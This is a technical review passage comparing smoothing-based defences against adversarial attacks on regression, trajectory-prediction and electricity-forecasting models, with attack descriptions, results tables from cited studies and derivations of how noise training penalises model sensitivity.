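# Smoothing-based defences for regression and forecasting models: training time versus test time

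## What is being attacked, and what does smoothing mean here?

A regression model outputs one or more continuous numbers, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or a car's position three seconds from now, rather than a category. A forecaster is a regression model that predicts future values of a series from its past values. Many forecasters return one best guess for each future step, while a probabilistic forecaster returns a distribution. A shopkeeper could use that distribution to estimate how many umbrellas would cover demand nine days out of ten, as well as how many will probably sell.

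Deep neural networks now do much of this work, and they share a weakness that researchers first noticed in image classifiers in 2013. A small, carefully chosen change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, can change the output a great deal. Smoothing defences try to reduce the effect of such changes by averaging either neighbouring values of the input or the model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. A defender can do this during training, at inference (when the finished model makes predictions), or both.

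### How an attack works

Let x be the input series, y the outcome observed later, and f the model. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the error of f(x + δ) against y as large as possible. Anyone could ruin a forecast by replacing the data, so every attack is limited to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the perturbation and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. The maximum norm counts only the largest single change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so an attacker can use the budget on one big change or spread it over many small ones.

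Attack budgets are measured in different ways. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) lets every value in the series change by up to 10%. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) divides each change by the value it alters and takes the Euclidean norm of the results. On that scale, a budget of 0.016 allows a 1.6% change to one stock price, 0.51% to each of ten prices, or 0.16% to each of a hundred. For vehicles, the natural unit is the metre. A percentage rise in error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack budget.

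Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start from the true input plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the input. It gives, for each input value, the direction in which the error grows. Nudge every value a little that way.
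3. Where the change now exceeds the budget, cut it back to the limit. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes one full-size step instead of many small ones. Black-box attackers either estimate the gradient from repeated queries or search for an effective perturbation by trial and error.

### No boundary to cross

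An attack on a classifier succeeds when the input crosses the boundary between two labels. Regression has no such boundary because the output is a number, and Dang-Nhu and colleagues show how this changes the attacker's problem. The attacker of a classifier seeks the smallest perturbation δ for which f(x + δ) equals a chosen wrong label t, while the attacker of a forecaster chooses a number t and brings f(x + δ) as close to it as possible within a limit on the size of δ.

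Harm to a regression or forecasting model is a matter of degree, because nearly any perturbation changes a continuous output somewhat. Whether the change matters depends on how the output is used. To get a yes-or-no verdict, researchers have to take a threshold from outside the model. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) chose half the width of a traffic lane, about 1.85 metres, because a predicted path that strays further probably ends in another lane.

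The defender's goal also changes, since a defence for a regression model can usually aim only to keep the prediction within some distance of what it would have been without the attack, whereas a classifier's defence can aim to keep the predicted class unchanged.

### Two goals that papers mix

A defence can aim for stability, which means keeping the prediction on the perturbed input close to the model's own prediction on the untouched input, or for attacked accuracy, which means keeping it close to the truth. Stability does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that always returns 100 is perfectly stable but useless. An attack can also change a forecast and make it more accurate. In one of the experiments by Su and colleagues, an attack on electricity-consumption data lowered one forecaster's mean squared error from 0.259 to 0.257.

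The two goals are connected because, by the triangle inequality, the error on a perturbed input is at most the clean error (the error on the untouched input) plus the distance the prediction moved. If a forecast misses by 5 units on clean data and the attacker can move it by at most 3, the attacked error is at most 8. Stability therefore preserves accuracy under attack only if the model was accurate on clean data.

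Papers mix the goals partly because attackers do. A real attacker does not know the future, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, computed perturbations using the model's clean forecast in place of the truth. In a single paper, Dang-Nhu and colleagues aimed their attack on electricity forecasts at a value 50% above or below the model's forecast, but took the targets for their attack on a trading strategy from the true returns.

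### Measuring the error

For vehicle paths, the usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the distance between predicted and true position averaged over all predicted time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step only. Both are normally in metres. Neither measures the direction of the error, which matters to an attacker who wants a car to seem to drift left, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear.

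For demand, traffic or prices, series differ wildly in scale, and researchers divide the scale out. Normalised deviation (ND) is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute reference values:

ND = Σ|prediction − reference| / Σ|reference|

Predictions of 90 and 110 against reference values of 100 and 100 have a total absolute error of 20, which is divided by the reference total of 200 to give 0.1. "Reference" is ambiguous in the way the previous section described. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses the true outcome as the reference in one experiment and the model's own earlier forecast in another. The two versions share a name and a formula, but the first measures accuracy and the second measures stability.

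A probabilistic forecast needs a measure that covers more than its centre. Weighted quantile loss scores the forecast for a chosen quantile level q. At q = 0.9, that forecast is the number the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. If the outcome is above the forecast, the loss is q times the gap; if it is below, the loss is (1 − q) times the gap. At q = 0.9, a forecast 10 units too low therefore gives a loss of 9, and one 10 units too high gives a loss of 1. Weighted quantile loss is twice the sum of these losses over all series and time steps, divided by the sum of absolute outcomes. At q = 0.5 it equals the normalised deviation of the median forecast. Papers often average it over several quantile levels.

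### How large is the threat?

Yoon and colleagues credit Dang-Nhu and colleagues with the first attack on probabilistic forecasters. Such a model predicts a distribution for the next step, draws a value from it, feeds the value back in and repeats. Its forecast is an average over random samples, so PGD-style attacks need a gradient through the sampling. Dang-Nhu and colleagues obtained one with the reparametrisation trick, which writes each sample as a predicted mean plus a predicted spread times a random draw that does not depend on the input. With the draws held fixed, the samples vary smoothly with δ.

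The attacks targeted two models, one that read 241 daily stock prices and predicted the next ten, and another that read 168 hours of electricity consumption and predicted the next day. On the stock data, a budget of 0.1, or roughly 0.6% per price if spread evenly, changed about 80% of the model's buy, sell or uncertain verdicts to the attacker's choice when the forecast was conditioned on a later price. The rate was very similar without that condition. On the electricity data, a budget of 1.0 produced an underestimate of at least 20% in 70% of cases, though that budget is much larger and allows a change of nearly 8% to every reading if spread evenly.

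In the vehicle attack, the attacker drives a car near a self-driving vehicle, along a path slightly different from an ordinary driver's, so that the self-driving vehicle mispredicts where the car will go next. Zhang and colleagues allowed each position to deviate by at most 1 metre and kept speed, acceleration and its rate of change within three standard deviations of the average in real traffic. They tested ten combinations drawn from three trajectory models and three datasets, using 100 scenarios from each dataset. White-box PGD raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average, and 62.2% of the attacks pushed the prediction more than half a lane off.

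Those averages are for attacks that need to spoil only one prediction. On Apolloscape, one of the datasets, such attacks raised ADE by 239%. When the attacker had to keep up the deception for three seconds, the increase was 142%, and the share of deviations beyond half a lane fell from 53.6% to 22%. Under a tighter budget, with deviations of at most 0.2 metres, ADE on Apolloscape still rose by 86%. Keeping the model secret didn't help much either, since a black-box search did about as well as PGD. The positions are two-dimensional and the constraints are tight, so there is little space to search for a good perturbation.

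The stock and electricity models were recurrent networks of a kind that newer designs have largely displaced, and the three trajectory models date from 2019 and 2020. But attacks also work on newer forecasters, though the damage varies widely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested six time-series foundation models, which are large forecasters pretrained on data from many fields and used without further training. PGD raised the error of one of them, TimesFM, to up to about 50 times its clean level. Three others that they could attack in the same way suffered far less, and in several cases the error rose by under a quarter. Such small increases can overstate a model's robustness. TimeMoE barely reacted to PGD on most datasets but did worse under a black-box search on all eight, so it probably seemed robust partly because PGD could not use its gradient.

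Su and colleagues, by contrast, found only modest damage when an attack had to change each reading consistently. A forecaster works through overlapping windows of history, so the reading for noon on Tuesday appears in many inputs. Ordinary attacks treat each window separately and may raise that reading in one and lower it in the next, which is impossible in a real record. The team instead allowed one change per reading, of at most 10%, and tested four recent forecasters on electricity-transformer data. Mean squared error rose by 4.6% on average under PGD and by 10.9% under an attack they designed for the constraint. The PGD figure probably understates the models' vulnerability, because the team adapted PGD by picking at random among its conflicting changes.

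Other 2026 attacks fall between or outside these extremes. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who works in real time with limited memory and strikes only at selected moments. It reports an increase in error of up to 2.42× from attacks on fewer than 10% of time steps. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), FGSM raised the ADE of one small network at one road crossing from about 0.05 to 1.125, and PGD raised it to 3.237. *DTP-Attack* (2026) targets one of the 2020 trajectory models with still less information. The attacker sets a threshold for the prediction error and uses only whether each attempt exceeds it. In one example, the attack started with a large random disturbance and shrank it over 2,007 queries to about 3% of its initial size, by the paper's measure, while the predictions still crossed lane boundaries.

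### Two things called smoothing

Input filtering locally averages the input series before passing it to the model. With a three-step average, the middle three values of the series 10, 10, 13, 10, 10 all become 11, so the spike of 3 shrinks to a bump of 1. The model then makes one ordinary prediction. Zhang and colleagues applied a simple linear filter of this kind to vehicle paths.

Randomised smoothing, by contrast, makes the input series rougher and smooths the relation between input and prediction. Yoon and colleagues' procedure for forecasters adds a random number to each value in the series, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. It then runs the base model (the model under protection) on the noisy series. It does this n times, with fresh noise each time. The defended prediction is the mean, the median or another summary of the n outputs,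 and a probabilistic forecaster can keep all n as its distribution. Each prediction therefore takes n runs of the model instead of one.

Neither has much to do with exponential smoothing, a classical forecasting method that happens to share the word.

### Where the smoothing goes

Each kind of smoothing can act in training, at inference or in both:

| Placement | Input filtering | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
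| Training only | Train on filtered series, predict from raw ones | Noise training: add fresh noise to the training inputs, then predict once from the raw input |
| Inference only | Filter incoming series for a model trained on raw ones | Randomised smoothing of an existing base model |
| Both | Filter the training series and the incoming ones | Noise training, then randomised smoothing |

Anyone with a finished model can add smoothing at inference, but the other two placements require retraining. Placement can also make the model's inputs differ from its training data, as when a model is trained on raw series and run on filtered or noisy ones, or trained on filtered series and run on raw ones.

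The labels in the literature do not follow this table. Zhang and colleagues use "train-time trajectory smoothing" to mean filtering both the training data and the test data, so it belongs in the bottom row. Their "test-time" smoothing belongs in the middle row, and one version of it filters only trajectories that a detector has flagged as suspicious. Yoon and colleagues use "randomized training" for noise in training only and "randomized smoothing" for noise at inference only, and they report the combination separately. Comparing a "train-time" result from the vehicle study with a "randomized training" result from the forecasting study therefore means comparing filtering at both stages with noise in training only.

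## What does filtering the input achieve, in training and at inference?

Input filtering helps when the attacker's changes fluctuate from one time step to the next and the real data change smoothly. Zhang and colleagues had reason to expect this of vehicle attacks, because their adversarial trajectories kept changing acceleration, which ordinary drivers rarely do. Averaging neighbouring positions should therefore remove much of the perturbation and leave most of the driving intact. The amount removed depends on the weights in the average, and any harm from filtering depends largely on whether the model was trained on filtered data.

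### What a weighted average removes

A simple filter replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour:

x′(t) = ¼ x(t − 1) + ½ x(t) + ¼ x(t + 1)

The weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) are the filter's kernel. The filter is linear, so filtering x + δ gives the filtered x plus the filtered δ, and the filter's effect on the perturbation δ does not depend on the data x. If δ alternates between +1 and −1, the filter removes it. At a step where δ is +1, both neighbours are −1, so the filter returns ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. If δ is +1 at every step, the filter returns ¼ + ½ + ¼ = 1 and leaves the perturbation unchanged.

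Other perturbations fall in between. Take a wave δ(t) = cos(wt), where the frequency w is the angle, in radians, by which the wave advances at each step. Its two neighbours at time t add up to 2 cos(w) cos(wt), so the filter returns

[½ + ½ cos(w)] · cos(wt)

The wave keeps its shape, but its height is multiplied by (1 + cos w)/2, called the gain. A wave that repeats every four steps (w = π/2) loses half its height, while one that repeats every twelve steps (w = π/6) loses only 7%. In hourly electricity data, a false 12-hour cycle would therefore pass through almost unchanged, and an attacker who knows about the filter can shift the budget towards slow changes like this.

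Zhang and colleagues used a three-point mean, with kernel (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its gain at frequency w is (1 + 2 cos w)/3, which is zero for a wave that repeats every three steps and −1/3 for the alternating perturbation. Their filter therefore inverts that perturbation and shrinks it to a third of its height, whereas the (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) kernel removes it completely.

Some evidence from outside forecasting suggests that frequency matters in practice. In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024), Gaussian filtering, another weighted average of neighbours, reduced the success of an attack that works through high frequencies on one of the models compared.

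A filter acts on the real signal as well as the perturbation. If a car moves at constant speed, the filter doesn't change its positions in the middle of the series, because they are evenly spaced and each one equals the average of its two neighbours. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and is sampled twice a second, the (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) kernel moves each interior position by 12.5 centimetres. That shift is tolerable, but the filter's effect at the end of the series is a problem.

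### The latest value has no successor

The most recent position is usually the most useful for predicting the next, but a symmetric filter cannot handle it because the value after it does not exist yet. The defender can leave this position unfiltered, which gives the attacker an unprotected place to put the perturbation, or average it with earlier positions, which introduces a lag.

The lag can be large. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 5 metres between samples taken twice a second. If the defender replaces its last position with the average of the last two, the car appears 2.5 metres behind where it is. The attacker in the vehicle study could move each position by at most 1 metre, so this filter displaces the last point two and a half times as far as the attacker could.

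The effect on the model's prediction depends on what else the defender filtered. If every position gets the same two-point trailing average, the whole path shifts back by 2.5 metres but the spacing stays at 5 metres, so the car appears in the wrong place at the right speed. If only the last position is averaged, the final step shrinks to 2.5 metres and the car seems to have halved its speed. The appendix formula of Zhang and colleagues covers positions only up to the second-to-last, so it is unclear from their paper which of these errors, if any, was present in their models' inputs.

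A model trained on lagged histories and true futures can learn to correct for a regular lag. It can learn that the car is half a step ahead of where it appears, and can infer that distance from the spacing of the filtered positions. A model trained on raw data doesn't learn this correction, so it starts its prediction from the lagged position, 2.5 metres too far back.

This is the main argument for filtering in training as well as at inference. However, wherever the gain is above zero, the filter shrinks a wave without deleting it, so a model that learns to restore the real signal could also restore some of the perturbation. Retraining should therefore lower the clean error, but it could raise or lower the attacked error.

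### The vehicle experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their defences on Apolloscape, where a model predicts six future positions from six past ones, spaced half a second apart. Of the three models they used, FQA predicts mainly from the last two positions, GRIP++ also uses each vehicle's heading, and Trajectron++ adds physical quantities such as velocity. The attacker knew the defence and ran every trial perturbation through the filter before computing the gradient. Because this attack was adaptive, meaning it was computed against the complete defended system, the results are more credible than those from a test in which the attacker is unaware of the filter.

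The defence that requires retraining had two parts. During training, the team added random perturbations to half the trajectories, within the physical limits that also bound the attacker, and doubled the maximum number of training iterations. They also filtered every trajectory, both in training and in testing. Together these measures cut the attacked error by 26% on average and raised the clean error by 11%. (The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 28%.)

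Filtering every test input to a model trained on raw data did much worse. The attacked error fell by 13%, but the clean error rose by 28%. The team attributes this to the mismatch between filtered test data and raw training data. The rise in clean error matters far more for a car, because nearly all the drivers it meets are honest.

They therefore added a detector that computes the variance of a vehicle's acceleration over time and flags the trajectory if the variance exceeds a threshold. It caught 88% of adversarial trajectories and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. Filtering only the flagged trajectories cut the error under attack by 12% and raised the error on clean data by 6%.

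| Defence | Attacked error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations in training, plus filtering in training and at inference | −26% | +11% |
| Filtering every input at inference only | −13% | +28% |
| Filtering only flagged inputs at inference | −12% | +6% |

The "train-time" defence also filters at inference, so the top two rows differ in whether the team retrained the model on filtered data. They also differ because the 26% includes the random perturbations, which alone reduced the attacked error on Trajectron++ by 24%. Filtering helped FQA, probably because it directly weakens the attack on the two positions that FQA relies on. The paper gives the other results for individual methods and models only as bars in a chart, and the averages are not enough to separate the benefit of retraining from that of the random perturbations.

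Zhang and colleagues average these percentages over six measures of error, four of which record deviation in a particular direction. On clean Apolloscape data, the average sideways deviation was under 5 centimetres for every model. A percentage change in a number that close to zero means very little, so the clean-error percentages are only rough. Under attack, ADE without a defence was about 3.4 times its clean level. If the 26% reduction applied equally to ADE, it would still be about 2.5 times its clean level.

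The detector's results are close to what would be expected if filtering had the same effect on flagged trajectories as on all trajectories: 88% of the 13% benefit is about 11%, and 27% of the 28% harm is about 8%. The detector helps by leaving most honest drivers' trajectories unfiltered, not by making the filter better at removing attacks. With one attacker among a thousand vehicles, it would still flag about 270 innocent ones. An attacker who knows the threshold could also try to keep the variance of acceleration below it. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who computes gradients through the filter, but not one who also evades the detector.

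In one of the team's case studies, a car drives straight ahead beside a self-driving vehicle, along a path that the attack perturbs by at most half a metre. The attack raises the average leftward error of the prediction from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so the car seems about to change lanes, and the self-driving vehicle brakes at 12 m/s². Retraining and filtering reduce the error to 0.91 metres. The predicted path still crosses the self-driving vehicle's path, but braking at 6 m/s² is enough. In another case, the attacker's uneven speed makes the model predict braking that never happens, and filtering works well because it evens out the speed.

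### A retest against adversarial training

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests these defences again on another dataset, nuScenes, and compares them with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model at every training step and trains it to predict correctly on the attacked inputs. The paper covers AgentFormer, a smaller version of AgentFormer without map input, and Social-GAN. The attack, 20 rounds of PGD, could move each coordinate by up to 0.5 or 1 metre, with no limits on acceleration.

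Each cell below gives the ADE in metres on clean data, under the 0.5-metre attack and under the 1-metre attack. Each model makes five predictions, and only the best one counts.

| Defence | AgentFormer | Small AgentFormer | Social-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 / 5.09 / 8.57 | 2.05 / 6.86 / 11.53 | 4.80 / 10.52 / 20.15 |
| Data augmentation | 2.10 / 4.35 / 7.22 | 2.31 / 5.54 / 9.32 | 5.41 / 8.85 / 17.25 |
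| Filtering in training and at inference | 2.11 / 4.19 / 6.79 | 3.14 / 5.67 / 9.31 | 5.50 / 8.74 / 16.51 |
| Filtering at inference only | 2.40 / 4.43 / 7.44 | 2.97 / 4.96 / 8.50 | 6.16 / 9.05 / 17.42 |
| Augmentation, plus filtering in training and at inference | 2.17 / 4.14 / 6.62 | 2.41 / 5.48 / 9.00 | 5.63 / 8.60 / 16.14 |
| Filtering flagged inputs at inference | 2.08 / 4.45 / 7.59 | 2.31 / 5.91 / 9.85 | 5.35 / 9.28 / 17.39 |
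| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 / 3.81 / 6.81 | 2.75 / 5.44 / 9.20 | 6.43 / 8.34 / 14.63 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 / 2.73 / 2.86 | 2.14 / 3.69 / 3.82 | 4.95 / 5.20 / 6.94 |

These results show the effect of retraining without added augmentation. On AgentFormer, filtering only at inference raised the clean error by 29% and cut the error under the 0.5-metre attack by 13%, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues found with other models and data. Training on filtered data as well limited the increase in clean error to 13% and improved the reduction under attack to 18%. Retraining also helped Social-GAN on both clean and attacked data.

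The small AgentFormer is an exception. Filtering only at inference cut its error under attack by 28%, compared with 17% with retraining, and the retrained model was also slightly worse on clean data. Cao and colleagues do not explain this. The retrained model may have learned to undo some of the filter's protection, but that would not explain its higher clean error. The difference on clean data may be due to chance, because the paper lists two clean errors for filtering only at inference, 2.97 and 3.07 metres, although the filter has no setting that should depend on the attack budget.

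There are two further reasons for caution. Cao and colleagues describe the augmentation as training on adversarial examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues used random perturbations, so the two versions may differ. Cao and colleagues also do not state whether they computed the attack through the filter. If they did not, the table makes filtering look more effective than it is.

Even so, filtering is much less effective than RobustTraj, the team's own form of adversarial training. On AgentFormer, RobustTraj cut the error under the 1-metre attack by 67%, compared with 23% for the best filtering defence, and raised the clean error by about 3 to 5%. Plain adversarial training was much less effective than RobustTraj, and at 1 metre it did slightly worse on AgentFormer than augmentation with filtering. Much of the difference between the two forms of adversarial training comes from how the attack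 used in training handles randomness. These models draw random numbers to generate several possible futures, which makes the attacker's gradient noisy and the training examples weak. RobustTraj replaces the random draw with its mean while it computes the attack. On the small AgentFormer, that change alone lowered the error under the 1-metre attack from 9.20 to 4.35 metres. RobustTraj had an advantage in these tests because it was trained against the kind of attack that the team used to test it.

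The strongest evidence against filtering is in the appendix, where Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison using Zhang and colleagues' physically constrained attack. With an attack budget of 0.5 metres, neither augmentation with filtering nor filtering flagged inputs changed the ADE under attack by more than 4% on any model. At 1 metre, augmentation with filtering reduced it by 12% on the small AgentFormer but raised it from 3.34 to 3.44 metres on the full one, where RobustTraj reduced it to 2.21 metres.

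The physical limits on the attacker probably explain why a defence that cut the error by 26% on Apolloscape did almost nothing here. Zhang and colleagues derived these limits from each dataset. On Apolloscape they allow forward acceleration of up to 9.9 m/s², against 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes, and the limit on how quickly that acceleration may change is more than four times as high. An attacker on Apolloscape can therefore produce much jerkier paths, which gives the filter more to remove. If Cao and colleagues kept the nuScenes limits, their attacker had to produce smoother paths. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) chose their attack partly because simple filters do not easily detect the paths it produces.

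Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner, which decides how the self-driving vehicle moves. They report ten cases in which attacks on the undefended model led to a collision. RobustTraj avoided all ten collisions, but augmentation with filtering did not prevent the crash in a case they illustrate.

### Filtering electricity demand

Vehicle histories of half a dozen positions give a filter little data to work with, but electricity forecasters read far longer series. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested filters on windows of 256 hourly readings with two large pretrained forecasters, TimesFM and TimeLLM. They left both forecasters unchanged, so the test covers filtering at inference only. They filtered only the inputs that a detector had rejected. Earlier work such as *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) had proposed a detector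 for these forecasters but no way to repair the inputs it flags.

The team compared several filters. Savitzky–Golay filtering fits a short polynomial curve around each reading and replaces the reading with the curve's value. A Kalman smoother combines each reading with the value predicted by a model of the series. A wavelet filter splits the window into a slow trend and several layers of finer detail, shrinks the detail and puts the window back together. In the adaptive version, the system finds a similar clean window in the same customer's history and uses it to decide how much to shrink each layer. If no past window is similar enough, the system skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast instead.

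| Filter | Input error removed | Distortion of clean inputs | Forecasts made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savitzky–Golay | 31.6% | 2.9% | 12.7% |
| Kalman smoother | 35.8% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Wavelet, fixed settings | 42.6% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Wavelet, adaptive | 63.4% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Wavelet, adaptive, with similarity check | 61.8% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The last column counts repaired inputs whose forecast error grew by more than 1%. This happens to about one in eight inputs repaired with Savitzky–Golay, even though the filter runs only on inputs that the detector has rejected. Knowing a customer's normal consumption pattern helps far more than choosing a more sophisticated general-purpose filter.

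Filtering does not always reduce forecast error as much as it reduces input error. On a dataset of American regional demand, the adaptive filter removed 83% of the input error caused by one attack. TimeLLM's forecast error fell by 89%, but TimesFM's fell by 22%. Shi and colleagues measured forecast error against the forecast from the clean input, not the demand that followed, so these results show that the forecasts became more stable, but not whether they became more accurate.

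The attacks were also crude by the standards of the vehicle studies. One was the query-based method from *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), and the other came from a generator of artificial anomalies. Both were black-box, and the team reports no attack computed against the detector and filter together. The disturbances were large: in all six combinations of dataset and attack, even after repair, the series was further from the clean one, in squared error, than a flat line at the clean average would have been. The percentages are therefore hard to apply to an attacker who changes each reading by a few per cent.

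Filtering worked least well when demand was unusual but genuine. In windows that contained rare events, the adaptive filter with the similarity check removed only 29.4% of the input error and made 9.7% of the repaired forecasts worse. The check allowed a repair in only 55% of the rejected windows, because the customer's history often contained nothing similar.

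## How does random noise work at inference, and how does it work in training?

Adding random noise at inference leaves the model unchanged and replaces each prediction with an average of the model's predictions on nearby inputs. Adding it in training produces a different model that relies less on any single input value. Unlike input filtering, neither method depends on the attacker's changes fluctuating from one time step to the next. The two methods sometimes produce almost the same predictions, but on a linear model, noise at inference has no effect, while noise in training can halve the damage from an attack or make it worse.

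### Averaging over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, described the standard version of the method for image classifiers. Their algorithm classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. A regression model has no labels to count, so the defender averages its outputs. If f is the base model and e is the independent normal noise added to the input values, at noise level σ, the smoothed model is

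g(x) = E[f(x + e)]

where E stands for the average over all possible draws of e. For a neural network there is usually no way to compute this average exactly, so the defender estimates it with the mean of the outputs on n noisy copies. The sampling error of this estimate is the standard deviation of f(x + e) divided by √n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Schumann and colleagues used 20 copies to predict vehicle paths. Cohen and colleagues could classify an image with 100, but used 100,000 when they wanted a certificate, a proven limit on what an attack can do.

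Some forecasters already draw many samples for each prediction. Yoon and colleagues drew 100 sample paths from their forecaster both with and without smoothing. Smoothing adds new random noise to the history for each path, so the forecaster has to process more histories but generates the same number of paths.

### What the average removes

In the one-input model f(x) = sin x + 0.1 sin 20x, the first term is the signal and the second is a ripple a tenth as high that repeats every 0.31 units. The ripple barely affects accuracy, but it makes the model easy to attack by making f steeper. The slope of f is cos x + 2 cos 20x, which reaches 3 at x = 0, and the ripple contributes 2 of that 3.

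Averaging over normal noise multiplies a wave sin kx by exp(−k²σ²/2). This is a gain, like that of the input filters, except that the frequency k now measures how quickly the prediction changes with the input and has nothing to do with time. With σ = 0.2, the gain is 0.980 for the signal and 0.0003 for the ripple, so

g(x) ≈ 0.980 sin x + 0.00003 sin 20x

The steepest slope falls from 3 to about 0.98, while the signal loses 2% of its height. If an attacker moves the input from 0 to 0.05, f's prediction rises by 0.134 and g's by 0.049. Most of the remaining rise is the signal's own response to a changed input, and any defence that removed it would also make the model respond less to real changes.

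When σ is 0.05, the noise is too small to average over a full ripple, and the steepest slope is still 2.2. When σ is 1, smoothing removes the ripple but also removes 39% of the signal.

The number of noisy copies also affects the sampling error of the prediction. At x = 0, the outputs on these copies have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so with 20 copies the sampling error is 0.047, almost as large as the change that the attack causes in g. Repeated predictions from the same input would then differ about as much as predictions from the clean and attacked inputs. With 2,000 copies the sampling error falls to 0.005.

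The slope of g at x is the average slope of f over the noisy inputs around x, so steep upward and downward slopes close together cancel out. If f has the same slope everywhere, averaging changes nothing. Averaging at inference therefore protects against sensitivity that varies from point to point, but not against a model that depends too heavily on one input variable throughout.

### Noise that suits the data

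Adding independent noise of the same scale to every reading simplifies the mathematics, but it may produce inputs unlike any real ones. Yoon and colleagues measured attacks relative to the size of each reading, so in those experiments they multiplied each reading by one plus a random number, which scales the noise with the size of the reading.

Adding noise to vehicle paths is harder, because small errors in position imply large errors in acceleration. If six positions half a second apart each receive independent noise with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, the accelerations calculated from them have errors of about 2.4 m/s². A driver holding a steady speed then seems to be switching hard between accelerator and brake. Schumann and colleagues therefore also tried adding the noise to the vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration, and recalculating the path, so that the noisy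 copies look like paths a car could drive. By their conversion formula, acceleration noise of only about 0.12 m/s² displaces the end of this path by roughly 25 centimetres.

When the forecaster is probabilistic, the way its samples are combined affects the spread of the forecast. Yoon and colleagues keep every sampled future in the forecast distribution, which usually makes the forecast intervals wider. Schumann and colleagues instead average whole sets of sampled trajectories. If the samples in each set are independent, as their description assumes, averaging 20 sets shrinks the spread within a set to about 22% of its original size. Their smoothed output is then closer to a single best guess repeated several times than to a distribution. Averaging the samples could also change the measured error even with no noise on the input, so a small gain is hard to attribute to the noise alone.

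### What noise does to the training loss

Noise training also runs the model on x + e, but it compares each output with the true outcome y before any averaging takes place. The expected squared loss for one training example is E[(f(x + e) − y)²]. To see what it rewards, add and subtract g(x) inside the bracket:

f(x + e) − y = [f(x + e) − g(x)] + [g(x) − y]

Squaring this gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The second bracket does not depend on e, and the first averages to zero because g(x) is by definition the mean of f(x + e). The product therefore vanishes, leaving

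E[(f(x + e) − y)²] = (g(x) − y)² + Var[f(x + e)]

Suppose the model returns 9 on one noisy copy and 13 on another, and the true value is 10. The squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1, and the variance of the two predictions is 4.

The first term is the squared error of the smoothed model. The second penalizes local sensitivity, so it grows when small changes to the input cause large changes in the output. Training on noisy inputs therefore pushes the model to be accurate on average around each training example and to vary little there.

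Averaging at inference has no such penalty, because it does not change f. A developer could also average n noisy predictions during training, before computing the loss, which would shrink the penalty to Var[f(x + e)]/n. Schumann and colleagues describe their noise training as training the smoothed model with one noisy copy of each input, redrawn at every pass through the data. Using one copy keeps the computation close to that of ordinary training but does not reduce the variance penalty.

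Without the penalty, training can undo the smoothing. Suppose the true outcome is sin x + 0.1 sin 20x, and the developer trains f so that its exact average g matches the outcome. Averaging reduces the ripple by a factor of about 3,000, so the best f has a ripple about 3,000 times as high as the outcome's. The smoothed model then reproduces the original function, and its steepest slope is 3 again. A real network is unlikely to learn anything so extreme, but training still pushes it in that direction. If each loss used a single noisy copy, the variance from such a ripple would be enormous, and training would remove the ripple.

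Squared error gives an equality. For any loss that is convex in the prediction, including absolute error and the quantile loss, the average loss over noisy predictions is still at least as large as the loss of the average prediction. Noise training therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss of the smoothed model. Cohen and colleagues use a version of this argument to justify noise training for classifiers.

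In their experiments, Yoon and colleagues add noise to every reading in a series. Their forecaster, DeepAR, learns from every step, so the outcome at one step becomes an input at the next, and both are noisy. With squared loss, independent zero-mean noise on the outcome adds a constant to the loss and leaves the best prediction unchanged. But DeepAR learns a whole distribution, and noisy outcomes encourage it to predict a wider one.

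### Noise as a penalty on slopes

Researchers trained models with noise to prevent overfitting long before they worried about attacks on neural networks. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training data and does worse on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this equivalence holds when the noise is small.

For small noise, the model is nearly a straight line plus a slight curve around each input. The expected loss is then approximately

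(f − y)² + σ²(f − y) · C + σ² · S

where C is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to its inputs, and S is the sum of its squared slopes. The term with C comes from the squared error of the smoothed model in the exact formula, because averaging a curved function shifts its value. The term with S comes from the variance. (Bishop's formula has an extra factor of one half on the C term, but this does not affect the conclusion.)

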